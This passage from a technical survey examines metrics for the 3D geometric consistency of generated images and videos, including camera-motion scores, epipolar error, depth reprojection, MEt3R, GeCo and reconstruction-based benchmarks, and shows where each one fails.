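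In many outputs, the camera barely moved. On the first step of the cycles, the median movement was 41% of the requested size, and 37.4% of outputs moved by a fifth of the requested size or less. Near-static outputs were more common on the way back. The formula still gives a near-static output a score between 0.75 and 0.78 if it drifts in the right direction, so a model's average motion score does not show how often the camera barely moved.

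The score also ignores movement along other axes. Long and colleagues chose this because real camera paths always contain some motion that is not in the request. But a model can move the camera half a metre forward and half a metre sideways without the sideways movement lowering its score. When GPT-Image-2 moved the camera, the camera's path pointed on average 44° away from the correct direction.

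Exact camera poses improve the direction of movement much more than the distance. HY-WorldMirror-2.0 moved in the right direction in at least 98% of steps, and its rotations were off by 2.5° on average. But it often moved much too far, so its average position error was 1.49 m even though no request exceeded 1.2 m. A tester who supplies exact poses still has to calibrate the distances.

### Scoring the whole camera pose

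Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialEdit*, score position and rotation together. They render scenes in the 3D program Blender, where they know every camera pose, and ask for movements around a chosen object. The requests turn the view in steps of 45°, tilt it in steps of 15°, or zoom. VGGT, a network that estimates geometry from several images at once, then places the input, the correct view and the generated view in one coordinate system. The viewpoint error is

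$$\mathrm{VE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert C_{\text{out}} - C_{\text{target}}\rVert}{\lVert C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{input}}\rVert} + \frac{\theta}{90^\circ}\right),$$

where the $C$ terms are camera positions and $\theta$ is the angle between the generated and the correct viewing direction, including any roll.

If a model returns its input, the first term is 1, because the camera is still the full requested distance from its target. For a 45° orbit the second term is 0.5, so the viewpoint error is 0.75. For a 90° orbit the viewpoint error is 1. An unmoved copy therefore no longer scores well, and movement in an unwanted direction raises the error.

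General image editors had average errors between 0.80 and 0.96. Three video models that took only text did worse, including Kling 2.5 at 1.05 and Veo 3.1 at 1.35. Xiao and colleagues don't report the error for returning the input unchanged, so it is hard to tell whether the editors did better than that. Their own model scored 0.24, but they trained it on half a million examples from the same kind of rendering pipeline as the test.

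They also checked whether a judge could replace the measurement. They rendered a series of views of one scene, picked one as the correct answer, and ranked the rest by how far they were from it. Ranking the views by viewpoint error gave a correlation of 0.93 with this true order, compared with 0.45 for the ranking by GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from 2025. Newer judges may do better, but they would need to be checked with the same test.

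### When the person turns and the room does not

When asked for a side view of a person, a model can also produce a false one by turning the person's head instead of moving the camera. Majid, Kim and Sapiro (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Generating Multi-View Images of a Person*, generated 40 frontal pictures of people in ordinary rooms. They asked four image-editing models for left and right views of each picture, using three wordings per view, and obtained 960 edits.

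They then removed the person from both images and measured the PSNR between the backgrounds. A real change of viewpoint should move nearly every background pixel, so a low PSNR is a good sign here. In 11 of the 12 combinations of editor and wording, the average PSNR was above 22 decibels, or a typical difference of less than 8% of the brightness range. An add-on for Qwen-Image-Edit, trained for camera movement, lowered the average to 11 decibels, or about 28%.

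The wording of the requests may be partly to blame. One of the three asked for a "side profile view of the person", which a turned head satisfies in a sense. When a request said "left", the editors also tended to point the face left, whereas moving the camera to one side makes the face point to the other. Majid and colleagues attribute the failure to how these models encode position, which they think encourages copying each patch of the input to the same place in the output. Their experiments measure only the outputs, so this explanation remains untested.

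A changed background could also be a different room. They therefore propose a second measure, the Head Scene Rotation Difference:

$$\mathrm{HSRD} = |\Delta\mathrm{yaw}_{\text{head}} - \Delta\mathrm{yaw}_{\text{scene}}|.$$

One network estimates how far the head turned relative to the camera. VGGT estimates how far the camera turned, using images in which the person is blacked out. If the camera moves 80° around a motionless person, both angles are 80° and the difference is 0. If the camera stays still and the head turns 80°, the difference is 80°. Blacking out the person adds little error. In a test, cutting human-shaped holes into real videos of buildings raised VGGT's average error in the horizontal angle from 1.2° to 1.5°.

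But the difference is also 0 if nothing turns at all. Majid and colleagues call this a "False Zero", so they also require the head to turn at least 30° in the expected direction. Of 400 outputs from the camera add-on, 297 met that requirement. Of those, only 169 also had a difference below 20°. In the other 128, the head had turned but the room had not turned with it. The best method tested gave a usable new viewpoint less than half the time.

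### Viewpoints described in words

People are more likely to ask for the sofa as seen from the window than to specify a view in degrees. *MindView* (2026) tests both kinds of request with 1,500 samples from 513 indoor scenes. The model receives six photographs of a scene and a written description of the view to generate. A real photograph from the target position serves as the reference.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-Image-2's score |
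|---|---|---|
| Translation | move without turning | 57.0 |
| Rotation | turn on the spot | 54.2 |
| Composition | move and turn in a given order | 48.2 |
| Relational object grounding | find an object from its relations to others and frame it as described | 59.4 |
| Target-facing reorientation | turn on the spot to face a named object | 66.8 |
| Object-centric repositioning | move to a given side of an object and face it | 62.4 |
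| Multi-cue viewpoint inference | work out position and direction from several objects around the viewer | 57.0 |

The overall score averages six measures. Similarity of DINO features and a judge's rating of the scene content measure what the image shows. The judge also rates the layout and the image quality. The last two measures score the camera's rotation and position, using VGGT's pose estimates. The rotation score falls from 100 for a perfect match to 0 at an error of 60°, and the position score falls to 0 at an error of 2 m.

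GPT-Image-2 had the highest overall score of the 11 models, 57.9 out of 100, and led on every task. Its rotation score of 49.9 is what a constant 30° error would give, and its position score of 39.1 corresponds to an error of 1.2 m, which is large in an ordinary room.

The models rank differently on content than on geometry. Nano Banana Pro beat SenseNova-U1.5 on the judge's content rating, 57.2 to 52.8, but lost on rotation (38.8 to 41.7) and position (39.0 to 43.2). Emu3.5 had the best position score, 49.9, but the second-worst content rating. GPT-Image-2 was only sixth on position.

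These position scores can be misleading because *MindView* does not first check that the camera moved. In a pure rotation, the correct position is the starting position, so a copy of the starting view scores close to 100 for position. In a pure translation, the same copy scores close to 100 for rotation. It loses points on both measures only when the request changes both position and rotation. This may partly explain why Composition was the hardest task for eight of the 11 models.

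All 11 models scored lower with ten photographs than with six, even though the share of the target view visible in at least one photograph rose from 88.4% to 92.0%. Long and colleagues found that giving seven models four photographs instead of one raised their average motion score from 0.52 to 0.58 but slightly reduced scene preservation. With four photographs, 62.2% of the first-step outputs most resembled one of the additional views, although only 0.6% were nearly exact copies. An evaluator who supplies extra photographs should therefore compare the output with each of them, since a model can seem to follow the request by moving towards a view it was given.

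## Checking geometry between pairs of views

After establishing that the camera moved, an evaluator checks whether each surface shifted in the image by the right amount for its distance. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves 0.2 m to the right without turning, the parallax formula gives a leftward shift of $500 \times 0.2 / Z$ pixels for a point at depth $Z$. A cabinet 2 m away should shift by 50 pixels, and a wall 5 m away by 20.

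Suppose the generated view shifts both the cabinet and the wall by 35 pixels. That shift corresponds to a depth of 100/35, or about 2.9 m, so the view places them at the same distance. The image still looks fine because everything is sharp and within 15 pixels of its correct position.

These two views alone do not prove an error, because a scene with both surfaces 2.9 m away would produce exactly these shifts. The evaluator also needs the depths in the first image, or a third view. Suppose the camera moves another 0.2 m, and the generator now draws the cabinet 100 pixels and the wall 40 pixels from their positions in the first view. The first and third views then put the surfaces at 2 m and 5 m, which contradicts the 2.9 m calculated for both from the first and second views. If the third view instead shifts both surfaces by 70 pixels, all three views fit a flat scene. The video is then self-consistent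 in 3D, and only a comparison with the depths of the real room can show that the generator flattened it.

### Epipolar error

A pixel in the first image fixes a direction from the camera but not a distance. The surface it shows could be anywhere along that line of sight. Seen from the second camera, the line of sight crosses the image as a line, called the epipolar line, and the surface has to appear somewhere on it. Write a pixel in the first image as $\mathbf{x} = (u, v, 1)^\top$ and its match in the second as $\mathbf{x}'$. The constraint is then

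$$\mathbf{x}'^\top F\, \mathbf{x} = 0.$$

The fundamental matrix $F$ has three rows and three columns. It depends on the camera's movement and internal settings, such as the focal length, but not on the scene. The Sampson error estimates how far a match is from meeting the constraint:

$$S = \frac{(\mathbf{x}'^\top F \mathbf{x})^2}{(F\mathbf{x})_1^2 + (F\mathbf{x})_2^2 + (F^\top\mathbf{x}')_1^2 + (F^\top\mathbf{x}')_2^2},$$

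where the subscripts pick out the first and second components of each vector. For the sideways movement in the example,

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&-1\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \frac{(v'-v)^2}{2},$$

so every epipolar line is a row of pixels. The cabinet and the wall both stay in their rows, and both have an error of 0. If the cabinet had moved the correct 50 pixels sideways but slipped 4 pixels upwards, its error would be 8. The score penalises a slip of 4 pixels across the line and ignores one of 15 pixels along it.

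*Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues, 2025) uses the Sampson error to score whole videos. The method takes every $N$-th frame and matches distinctive points between successive ones with SIFT, a hand-designed method from 1999. It then fits $F$ with RANSAC, which tries many small random subsets of the matches and keeps the solution that the most matches support. The video's score is the mean error over all matches and frame pairs. Because $F$ is estimated from the video itself, the score measures whether some camera movement explains the matches, even if it isn't the movement the user requested.

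To test the score, they added random noise to the matched points and checked whether it still ranked pairs of videos in the same order. Noise of 20 pixels left 98% of the rankings unchanged, 40 pixels left 82%, and 60 pixels left 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also compared generated videos with real footage of static scenes. Real videos had a median error of 5.2, against 7.4 for the better generated video in each pair and 18.9 for the worse one. Because the same score sorted the generated videos into better and worse, a gap between those two groups was guaranteed, and the lower error of real footage is better evidence that the score works.

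The choice of matcher affects the score. LightGlue, a newer learned matcher, found matches in the clean parts of flawed frames, which made the error misleadingly low.

In their main experiment, Kupyn and colleagues used the score to train Wan 2.1, an open video model. They generated three videos for each of 54,000 prompts and trained the model to favour those with lower epipolar error. The average error fell from 0.190 to 0.131 (on a different scale from the medians above). Human raters judged 71.8% of the videos geometrically consistent after training, up from 54.1%.

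So the error does reflect something people can see. But the annotators also judged visible artifacts and unstable motion, and part of the gain may come from smoother camera work or from less motion. A frozen video has no epipolar error, so the researchers added a penalty for lack of change over time. A standard measure of the amount of motion still fell from 0.751 to 0.710 with the penalty, and to 0.627 without it.

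### Comparing depths

A depth comparison can catch errors along the epipolar line. Lu and colleagues estimate the depth and camera pose of each frame and reproject the pixels of one frame into another. For a pixel $p$ in frame $s$, let $\hat D_{s\to t}(p)$ be the depth that its surface should have from the camera of frame $t$, and let $q(p)$ be the pixel where it lands. The error is

$$E(s \to t) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega} \frac{|\hat D_{s\to t}(p) - \hat D_t(q(p))|}{\hat D_t(q(p))},$$

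where $\Omega$ contains the pixels that land inside the second image and that no other surface hides. The comparison runs in both directions, over frame pairs half a second apart and two seconds apart.

In the example, suppose the first depth map puts the cabinet at 2 m and the wall at 5 m, and the second puts both at 2.9 m. The error is about 0.30 for the cabinet and 0.75 for the wall. Lu and colleagues allow a 10% tolerance when they check for hidden points, which usually means that a point counts as hidden if it lands more than 10% behind the visible surface. The wall lands 75% behind it, so the test would discard the larger error as an occlusion. Projecting from the second view back into the first recovers that error, because there the wall lands in front of the surface it should match.

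A second test checks whether different parts of the image agree about scale. It divides the target image into a 4 × 4 grid and takes, for each cell $j$, the median ratio $\rho_j$ of observed to projected depth. The error is

$$E_{\text{scale}} = \operatorname{median}_j \left| \log \rho_j - \operatorname{median}_k \log \rho_k \right|.$$

If one depth map is twice as deep as the other everywhere, the error is 0, which is correct because the overall scale is arbitrary. If the cabinet fills half the cells and the wall fills the rest, the error is 0.46. But the outer median hides local faults. When nine cells are right and seven are wrong by a factor of two, the error is still 0, so a single piece of furniture at the wrong scale can go unnoticed.

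The depth test can miss the flattened room, depending on where the depths come from. A network that takes both frames as input may fit the equal shifts by placing the cabinet and the wall at 2.9 m in both depth maps, in which case the maps agree and the test finds no error. If the network relies more on what cabinets and walls usually look like, it will place them at different depths and the test will detect the error. Sensor depth for the input image avoids this problem, but it is available only for scanned scenes.

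Among world models, HY-WorldPlay had the best depth and regional-scale scores, although it ranked 16th of 19 in camera control. On 3D self-consistency, a score that also includes feature matching and reconstruction, text- and image-to-video models averaged 69.9 and world models averaged 59.7. Part of that lead may come from easier comparisons, because Lu and colleagues choose frame pairs by time, and a model whose camera moves less in two seconds gets more similar pairs.

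As a check on the benchmark, 20 people ranked videos from six models on 90 cases. For each of the six main scores, including 3D self-consistency, the rank correlation between the human ratings and the automatic results was at least 0.86 across models. This supports the order of the models but does not show how often the depth test finds a given error in an individual clip.

When the camera moves forward, a simpler depth check is available. PDI-Bench, the benchmark in *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026), measures perspective distortion, using software that segments objects, tracks points and reconstructs the scene in 3D. Its Perspective Distortion Index builds on the relation

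$$h = \frac{fH}{Z},$$

where $h$ is an object's height in the image, $H$ its physical height and $Z$ its depth. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a chair 1 m tall should be 100 pixels high at 5 m and 250 pixels high at 2 m. If it grows to only 150 pixels, the chair has shrunk to 0.6 m on the way.

Epipolar error is nearly useless for detecting when an object straight ahead grows too slowly as the camera moves forward. The epipolar lines spread out from the point the camera is heading for, and the object's points stay on those lines whatever its rate of growth. The height relation can also mislead, because a zoom changes $f$, a chair that tips over changes its apparent height, and an error in the estimated depth looks the same as a change in size.

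### Comparing warped features

*MEt3R* compares what surfaces look like. It needs no camera poses because DUSt3R, a network that reconstructs a scene from two photographs, assigns a 3D point to every pixel of both images in one coordinate system. The method attaches DINO features to these points and renders both sets from the first camera. It then averages the cosine similarity over the pixels that both sets cover. If $S(I_1, I_2)$ is this average, and $S(I_2, I_1)$ is the result with the images swapped, the score is

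$$\mathrm{MEt3R}(I_1, I_2) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S(I_1, I_2) + S(I_2, I_1)\big).$$

It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

To validate the score, the researchers chose four generators whose ranking they could predict from the models' designs. Each generator received the first frame of 100 house-tour videos and generated 80 more views from each. The table gives averages over neighbouring views. For comparison, it also includes the PSNR after warping one frame onto the next by optical flow, where higher is better.

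| Source of the views | MEt3R | PSNR after warping |
|---|---|---|
| GenWarp, which generates each view separately from the input | 0.120 | 21.4 |
| PhotoNVS, which generates each view from the one before | 0.069 | 25.1 |
| MV-LDM, which generates several views together | 0.036 | 28.5 |
| DFM, which renders its views from an internal 3D representation | 0.026 | 39.6 |
| Real video | 0.022 | 33.5 |

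MEt3R gives the expected order, with real video first. PSNR is higher for DFM than for real video because DFM's frames are blurry, which makes them easy to match pixel by pixel. Real video's MEt3R score of 0.022 is the practical lower limit, and it comes from small errors in DUSt3R and DINO.

The floor depends on image size. Halving the width and height from 256 to 128 pixels raised the score for real video by 48% but DFM's by only 6%. That works out to about 0.033 for real video and 0.027 for DFM, so DFM scores better than real video at the smaller size. Anyone who uses MEt3R should therefore also run it on real footage at the same resolution and be wary of small differences near the floor.

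The flattened room would probably pass this test too. DUSt3R receives only the two images, and it can place both the cabinet and the wall at 2.9 m, which makes the features line up. DINO features also change little when an object keeps its identity but bends or stretches. Kupyn and colleagues trained one copy of their video model to prefer low MEt3R scores and another to prefer low epipolar error. Both copies scored 0.049 on MEt3R, but epipolar error was 0.176 for the first and 0.131 for the second. The second copy's lower error is expected because it was trained on that measure, but an evaluator using only MEt3R would have missed the difference.

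### Comparing optical flow with rigid motion

Gu, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *GeCo*, look for bending and stretching directly. For each frame, they compare it with its neighbours in four steps:

1. An optical-flow network estimates how far each pixel moved.
2. VGGT estimates depth and camera pose, from which they compute how far each pixel would move if the scene were rigid.
3. They subtract the rigid motion from the observed motion. The remainder, $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$, should be close to zero in a static scene.
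4. They project the neighbour's depth map into the frame and record the difference in depth, $\Delta z$.

To combine pixels with depth units, they divide each by a matching quantity:

$$m^2 = (\Delta u / f_x)^2 + (\Delta v / f_y)^2, \qquad s = |\Delta z| / D, \qquad M = \sqrt{c\,m^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths, $D$ is the pixel's depth, and $c$ is 1 where both frames show the surface and 0 elsewhere. In the example, if VGGT places the cabinet at 2 m and the wall at 5 m, the expected shifts are 50 and 20 pixels, but the observed shift is 35 for both. Each surface is off by 15 pixels, so $m = 0.03$. If VGGT places both surfaces at 2.9 m, then $m$ is 0 and GeCo also misses the error.

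GeCo outputs an error map for every frame, so a user can see which part of the scene warped. Gu and colleagues validated it on two test sets of real footage that they deliberately damaged. In the first, they bent foreground objects by a known amount in 200 clips. The second has 30 clips in which an empty spot passes behind something and reappears with a new object in it. In the table, accuracy is how often a score picks out the one warped frame in a clip. Average precision (AP) measures how well the error map ranks damaged pixels above the rest, with 100% for a perfect ranking.

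| Task | MEt3R | Flow term only | Depth term only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the warped frame, clips of single objects (accuracy) | 6.8% | 71.6% | 42.1% | 55.7% |
| Find the warped frame, indoor clips (accuracy) | 15.4% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Mark the warped area, clips of single objects (AP) | 16.3% | 64.9% | 25.6% | 60.6% |
| Mark the warped area, indoor clips (AP) | 30.3% | 87.1% | 51.7% | 82.7% |
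| Mark the new object after occlusion (AP) | 46.5% | 4.4% | 62.4% | 83.5% |

The clips average 20 frames, so guessing would find the warped frame 5% of the time, and MEt3R barely beats that on single objects. The flow term is best at finding warps but barely detects the new object, because a previously hidden surface has no flow to compare. The combined score is best for new objects but worse than flow alone in three of the four warp tests, so it makes sense to report the two terms separately. Gu and colleagues designed the damage to match what their two terms measure, so the gap to MEt3R may be smaller for the mixed faults of real generators.

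They then scored 2,560 videos from eight models, all with prompts for static scenes. Indoors, LTX-Video had a combined error of 0.038, against 0.196 for Google's Veo 3.1. But LTX-Video's picture content moved by a total of 21% of the image diagonal per clip, while Veo's moved by 136%. Comparing Veo with Sora 2 is more informative, because Veo had the lower combined error (0.196 against 0.226) with almost twice the movement.

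### When the camera only turns

All scores that rely on parallax are unreliable when the camera rotates without changing position. A single matrix $H$, called a homography, then maps every pixel $\mathbf{x}$ exactly to its new position $\mathbf{x}' = H\mathbf{x}$, up to a scale factor. The fundamental matrix is no longer unique, because for any vector $\mathbf{e}$, the matrix $F = [\mathbf{e}]_\times H$ satisfies the epipolar constraint for every match, where $[\mathbf{e}]_\times$ is the matrix that takes the cross product with $\mathbf{e}$. A fitting program can return any of these matrices, so the resulting epipolar lines are meaningless.

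*Illusion or Integrity?* (Xue, Fei and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoCon-Bench, which automatically chooses between a homography and a fundamental matrix. It runs DUSt3R on the first and last frames of a clip to estimate the camera's displacement. If no component of the displacement exceeds 0.04, in units where the scene has a size of about 1, it uses a homography. Otherwise it uses a fundamental matrix. It then masks moving objects and fits the chosen model to background matches between neighbouring frames. It reports the inlier ratio, which is the share of matches that fit within a tolerance (2 pixels for the homography), and the geometric error, which is the median error of the matches that fit.

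They calibrated the threshold on 300 clips from Runway, Sora and Wan. A value near 0.04 best separated clips whose prompts specified camera displacement from those whose prompts did not, but the separation was rough. When the prompt specified pure rotation, the program still found displacement in 59% of Runway clips, 50% of Sora clips and 63% of Wan clips. Either the generators moved the camera instead of only turning it, or DUSt3R detected movement that was not there. Real footage from a camera on a fixed tripod would help distinguish these explanations.

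The two mistakes have different effects. A homography predicts the exact point where a match should be, while a fundamental matrix predicts only a line, so a rotating clip mistakenly tested with the fundamental matrix gets an easier test. Xue and colleagues found lower errors and more inliers with the fundamental matrix on all three platforms, and they treat this as evidence that it describes the backgrounds better. But because it is a looser constraint, it would produce lower errors and more inliers even if it did not describe the backgrounds better.

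Choosing the model from the first and last frames also fails when the camera returns to its starting point. A camera that moves a metre to the side and back has no net displacement, so the program treats the clip as a rotation and may count correct parallax as an error. For such paths, the program should choose the model based on the frames being compared.

Comparing neighbouring frames is a weak test. Sora's median displacement was 0.050. With a focal length of 500 pixels, that moves a point at depth 1 by 25 pixels over the clip, but by only about 0.2 pixels between neighbouring frames if the movement is steady. This is a tenth of the tolerance, so a background could drift badly over five seconds while nearly every match passes.

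### Small movements, blank walls, moving objects and new surfaces

Little parallax causes a milder form of the same problem. If the camera in the first example moves 2 cm instead of 20 cm, the wall shifts by 2 pixels. A one-pixel error can then change its estimated depth from 5 m to 10 m. Frames further apart give more parallax but share less of the scene, so it makes sense to test at more than one interval, as Lu and colleagues do.

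SIFT finds no points to match on a blank wall. The epipolar error covers only matched points, so the wall can bulge from frame to frame without increasing it. Repeated patterns such as tiles can produce a large error in a correct video, because the matcher may pair one tile with its neighbour. Kupyn and colleagues report both kinds of mistake and add motion blur as a third cause.

Moving objects break the assumption that one camera movement accounts for all motion between two views. RANSAC usually discards them as outliers, while GeCo marks them as errors, which is correct if the scene should be static. Gu and colleagues found that video models kept spinning a globe even when the prompt asked for a motionless one, and GeCo highlighted the globe's surface.

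GeoCon-Bench instead masks moving objects and scores each one by how well a single affine transformation (a combination of shift, rotation, scaling and shear) fits its optical flow. This works for a car that should drive past. But if a generator lets a wardrobe slide across the floor and the segmentation program masks it as a moving object, the wardrobe is left out of the background test and passes the object test because it slides without bending.

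Epipolar error and optical flow cannot score surfaces that come into view for the first time, and MEt3R and Orbia's depth test exclude them. A generator still must not place objects in space that an earlier view's depth shows to be empty. If the first view showed the far wall across an empty stretch of floor, a later view cannot show a table in that line of sight. GeCo's depth term can detect such a table if both views fall within the same window, which lasts about three seconds in the tests of video models.

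## Checking that one 3D scene explains all the views

Comparisons over a few seconds can miss errors that build up slowly. Suppose the camera circles a chair, and every half second the generator draws the chair 2% larger than before while the room stays the same size. Over 20 steps the error compounds to

$$1.02^{20} \approx 1.49,$$

so after ten seconds a chair that began 1 m tall is 49% taller. If the depth network reads the extra size as nearness, the depth test in *Orbia* finds an error on the chair of about 2% between frames half a second apart and 8% between frames two seconds apart. Both are below the 10% tolerance that the test uses to identify hidden points, and neither reveals how far the chair has drifted.

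The total error grows this large because the steps are all biased in the same direction. If each step were off by 2% in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical total after 20 steps would be about 9% ($2\% \times \sqrt{20}$).

Comparing the first frame with the last would expose the chair's growth, but checking every pair in a 357-frame clip would take 63,546 comparisons. Even that could miss an error, because the silhouettes of the divided box showed that every pair can be consistent when no single scene could produce all the views. Evaluators therefore build one scene from many frames and check whether it reproduces the video.

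Even this check cannot catch every drift. If a generated corridor drifts wider as the camera moves down it, and the early and late frames share no surfaces, a 3D corridor that is wider at the far end explains all the views. Detecting this drift requires the camera to see the same surfaces at widely separated times.

In *VideoGPA*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a local epipolar check with a scene-level check. The scene-level check uses VGGT to estimate depth and camera poses for ten frames, merges all the points into one coloured cloud, and projects the cloud back into each frame. Its error combines the squared pixel difference and LPIPS between each projection and the original frame. The epipolar check can miss collapsed textures and frozen regions, and they show a corrupted video that passes it but has a high scene-level error.

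They also trained one copy of the video model CogVideoX to reduce scene-level error and another to reduce epipolar error. When 25 people picked the best of four image-to-video results, they chose the first copy's 53.5% of the time and the second's 22.4%. However, the first copy's scene-level error was almost the same as the original model's (0.483 against 0.485). The participants were judging visual quality as well as consistency, so their preference is weak evidence about 3D consistency alone.

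Another weakness of the score is that the point cloud used to reproduce each frame includes points from that frame, which makes a good match easier to get.

### Predicting frames left out of the reconstruction

Lu and colleagues avoid this by keeping some frames out of the reconstruction:

1. Depth Anything 3 estimates the camera pose, focal length and depth for frames sampled from the video.
2. The evaluation program selects 64 context frames and 16 held-out frames, both spread evenly over the video.
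3. Depth Anything 3 predicts a Gaussian scene from the context frames in a single pass.
4. The program renders this scene from the 16 held-out camera poses and compares the results with the generated frames, using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

In the chair example, the context frames show the chair at many sizes, so the Gaussian scene contains several overlapping outlines or a blurred average of them. The scene then matches the held-out frames poorly.

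Local and scene-level results can differ widely for the same model. The world model FantasyWorld ranked second of 19 world models in feature agreement between pairs of views, at both half a second and two seconds, but second to last in reconstruction PSNR. It ranked higher on the other two reconstruction measures, 12th for SSIM and 13th for LPIPS. Among the eight text- and image-to-video models, HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the second-best depth agreement but the lowest reconstruction PSNR.

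One possible cause is how these models extend a video. In these tests, FantasyWorld generated 81 frames at a time and HunyuanVideo 121, and each new piece started from only the last frame of the previous one. Most pairs of nearby frames fall within one piece, so they can agree even if the scene changes between pieces. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Cosmos3-Nano also continued from a single frame and had one of the higher PSNR scores.

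A high reconstruction score can also come from a lack of detail. ABot-World and Astra had the two highest PSNR scores among world models, 88.46 and 88.38 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. They also had the two lowest scores for visual quality, and ABot-World had the worst depth agreement of all 19 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that output with little detail is easier to reproduce. A smooth grey wall, for example, looks much the same even if the reconstruction puts it in the wrong place.

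The spacing of the frames makes the test easier too. Eighty frames over 22 seconds are about 0.3 seconds apart, so a held-out frame usually has a context frame close by. An evaluator could make the test stricter by holding out a continuous stretch of several seconds in which the camera sees surfaces from the context frames from new positions. The evaluator would have to exclude surfaces that no context frame shows.

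### Fitting two scenes to one object

A second approach builds two scenes from the same set of views and compares them. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) developed it in *MVGBench* for models that generate views from all around an object given one picture of it.

Developers of models that generate new views usually compared each generated view with a real one. This penalises valid guesses about what the input photo doesn't show. For example, if a backpack has a pocket on the back that the photo doesn't show, a model that draws a plain back loses points.

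The comparison can even give a better score to a generator that blends the possible answers than to one that picks between them. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A generator that picks one of the two is completely wrong half the time, so its expected squared error is 1/2. A generator that always paints the pixel grey (0.5) has an error of only 1/4, although the real object is never grey.

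Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with Zero123, which generates each view separately, and SV3D, which builds on a video model and generates the views together. In their example, Zero123's views are visibly inconsistent with one another, but it scores better than SV3D in the comparison with real images.

Their own test divides the generated views into two sets and fits a Gaussian scene to each. If all the views show one object, the two scenes should be nearly the same. They compare the shapes by Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. They also render both scenes from the same cameras and compare the depth maps and images. The PSNR between the two sets of images is called cPSNR, for consistency PSNR.

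These comparisons don't require the real object, so a model can invent any back for its object as long as both scenes contain the same one. But the fitting assumes that each view came from the requested camera pose, so a model that draws a coherent object from the wrong angles also loses points.

Real views of an object are consistent by construction, so testing them gives the best achievable score. Across four camera arrangements, their cPSNR was between 30.3 and 30.8 decibels. The fitting itself therefore adds some error, but about the same amount for each arrangement.

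They then tested 12 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the table shows six of them. "Quality" is the share of outputs that a vision-language model judged good overall. The scanned objects are computer-rendered, and the photographs show real objects.

| Model | cPSNR, scanned objects | Quality | cPSNR, photographs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyncDreamer | 26.8 | 53% | 25.3 | 12% |
| SV3D | 26.8 | 77% | 23.7 | 29% |
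| Hi3D | 24.6 | 87% | 20.9 | 35% |
| V3D | 23.8 | 81% | 15.9 | 32% |
| Vivid123 | 21.7 | 63% | 15.3 | 49% |
| Zero123 | 17.4 | 73% | 13.2 | 38% |

No model was best at both consistency and quality. On photographs, SyncDreamer had the most consistent views of the 12 models but the lowest quality, while Vivid123 had the highest quality but poor consistency. Video-based models such as SV3D balanced the two better. All six models did worse on photographs, and V3D lost eight decibels. None of the 12 did well on pictures taken from high above the object, and fine structures such as bicycles and flowers were the hardest to keep consistent.

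Xie and colleagues point out that a set of pure white images would be perfectly consistent, so they measure quality separately. Astra's result in *Orbia* looks like a milder case of the same problem.

Splitting the views into an early set and a late set is better for detecting drift than alternating them between sets, provided that both sets show the same surfaces. If the chair grows by 2% per view over 20 views, its average size differs by 22% between the first ten views and the last ten, but by only 2% between the odd-numbered and even-numbered views.

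### The six Sora videos

Researchers began using reconstruction to test video generators soon after OpenAI presented its video model Sora in February 2024. In *Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected clips from OpenAI's website and reported numbers for six of them, including views of the Amalfi coast, an art museum and a Minecraft world. They gave the first frame of each clip and its prompt to two competing models, Runway's Gen-2 and Pika, to get videos of the same scenes.

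"Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency" used COLMAP to estimate camera poses and Gaussian splatting to build a 3D scene from each video. Sora's scenes were clearly more complete and detailed than those from Gen-2 and Pika. But the paper presented these scenes only as pictures, and all its measurements came from pairs of frames. It used SIFT to match points between frames 30 apart, then filtered the matches with RANSAC, which kept 62% to 78% of Sora's matches, compared with 10% to 40% for Gen-2 and 5% to 30% for Pika. As the gap between frames grew, Sora's share fell slowly and the others' fell sharply.

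They concluded that Sora was far ahead in geometric consistency, which they treated as a proxy for how well its videos followed real-world physics. Sora won on all six scenes. If it and a competitor were equally good, that would happen only once in 64 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is a more serious problem, because OpenAI had chosen the Sora clips for its own showcase, while the competitors had to continue from a frame that Sora had generated. Sora's clips were also longer and showed each scene from more positions, which makes reconstruction easier regardless of how consistent the scene is. One Gen-2 video could not be reconstructed because the camera hardly moved.

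The study showed that ordinary software could build a recognisable 3D scene from a video generator's clips, which was new and surprising at the time. But six showcase clips could not show how often Sora managed this, and scores for pairs of frames could not show that one scene explained a whole clip. The inference from geometry to physics was even weaker, because a scene can have perfect geometry while a dropped glass floats in the air.

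Later tests used far more videos and found less impressive results. In the GeCo tests, Sora's successor Sora 2 did worse than Veo 3.1. *GeoT2V-Bench* (Fan and Favaro, 2026) reconstructed 3,840 clips from 12 versions of openly available models, with each version producing four clips for each of 80 prompts. Its measures often gave conflicting results. Some clips were easy to reconstruct because the camera barely moved, while the reconstructions of others matched single frames well but not the motion between them. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (Höllein and Nießner, 2026) still found that the frames of current video models produced several misaligned copies of the same surface.

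### Adding one view to an existing reconstruction

An image editor may return only one new view, which is not enough to build a scene from. Liu, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a score for this case in *SpatialASM*. They were using generated views to teach vision-language models to reason about space and needed to remove views with incorrect geometry.

Their Geometry Perturbation score, or GeoP, measures how much a new view changes the reconstruction of the original images. A network first builds a point cloud $M$ from the originals. It then builds a second cloud $M^+$ from the originals plus the generated view, in the same coordinate system. The score is

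$$\mathrm{GeoP} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \min_{q \in M^+} \lVert p-q \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{q \in M^+} \min_{p \in M} \lVert q-p \rVert^2.$$

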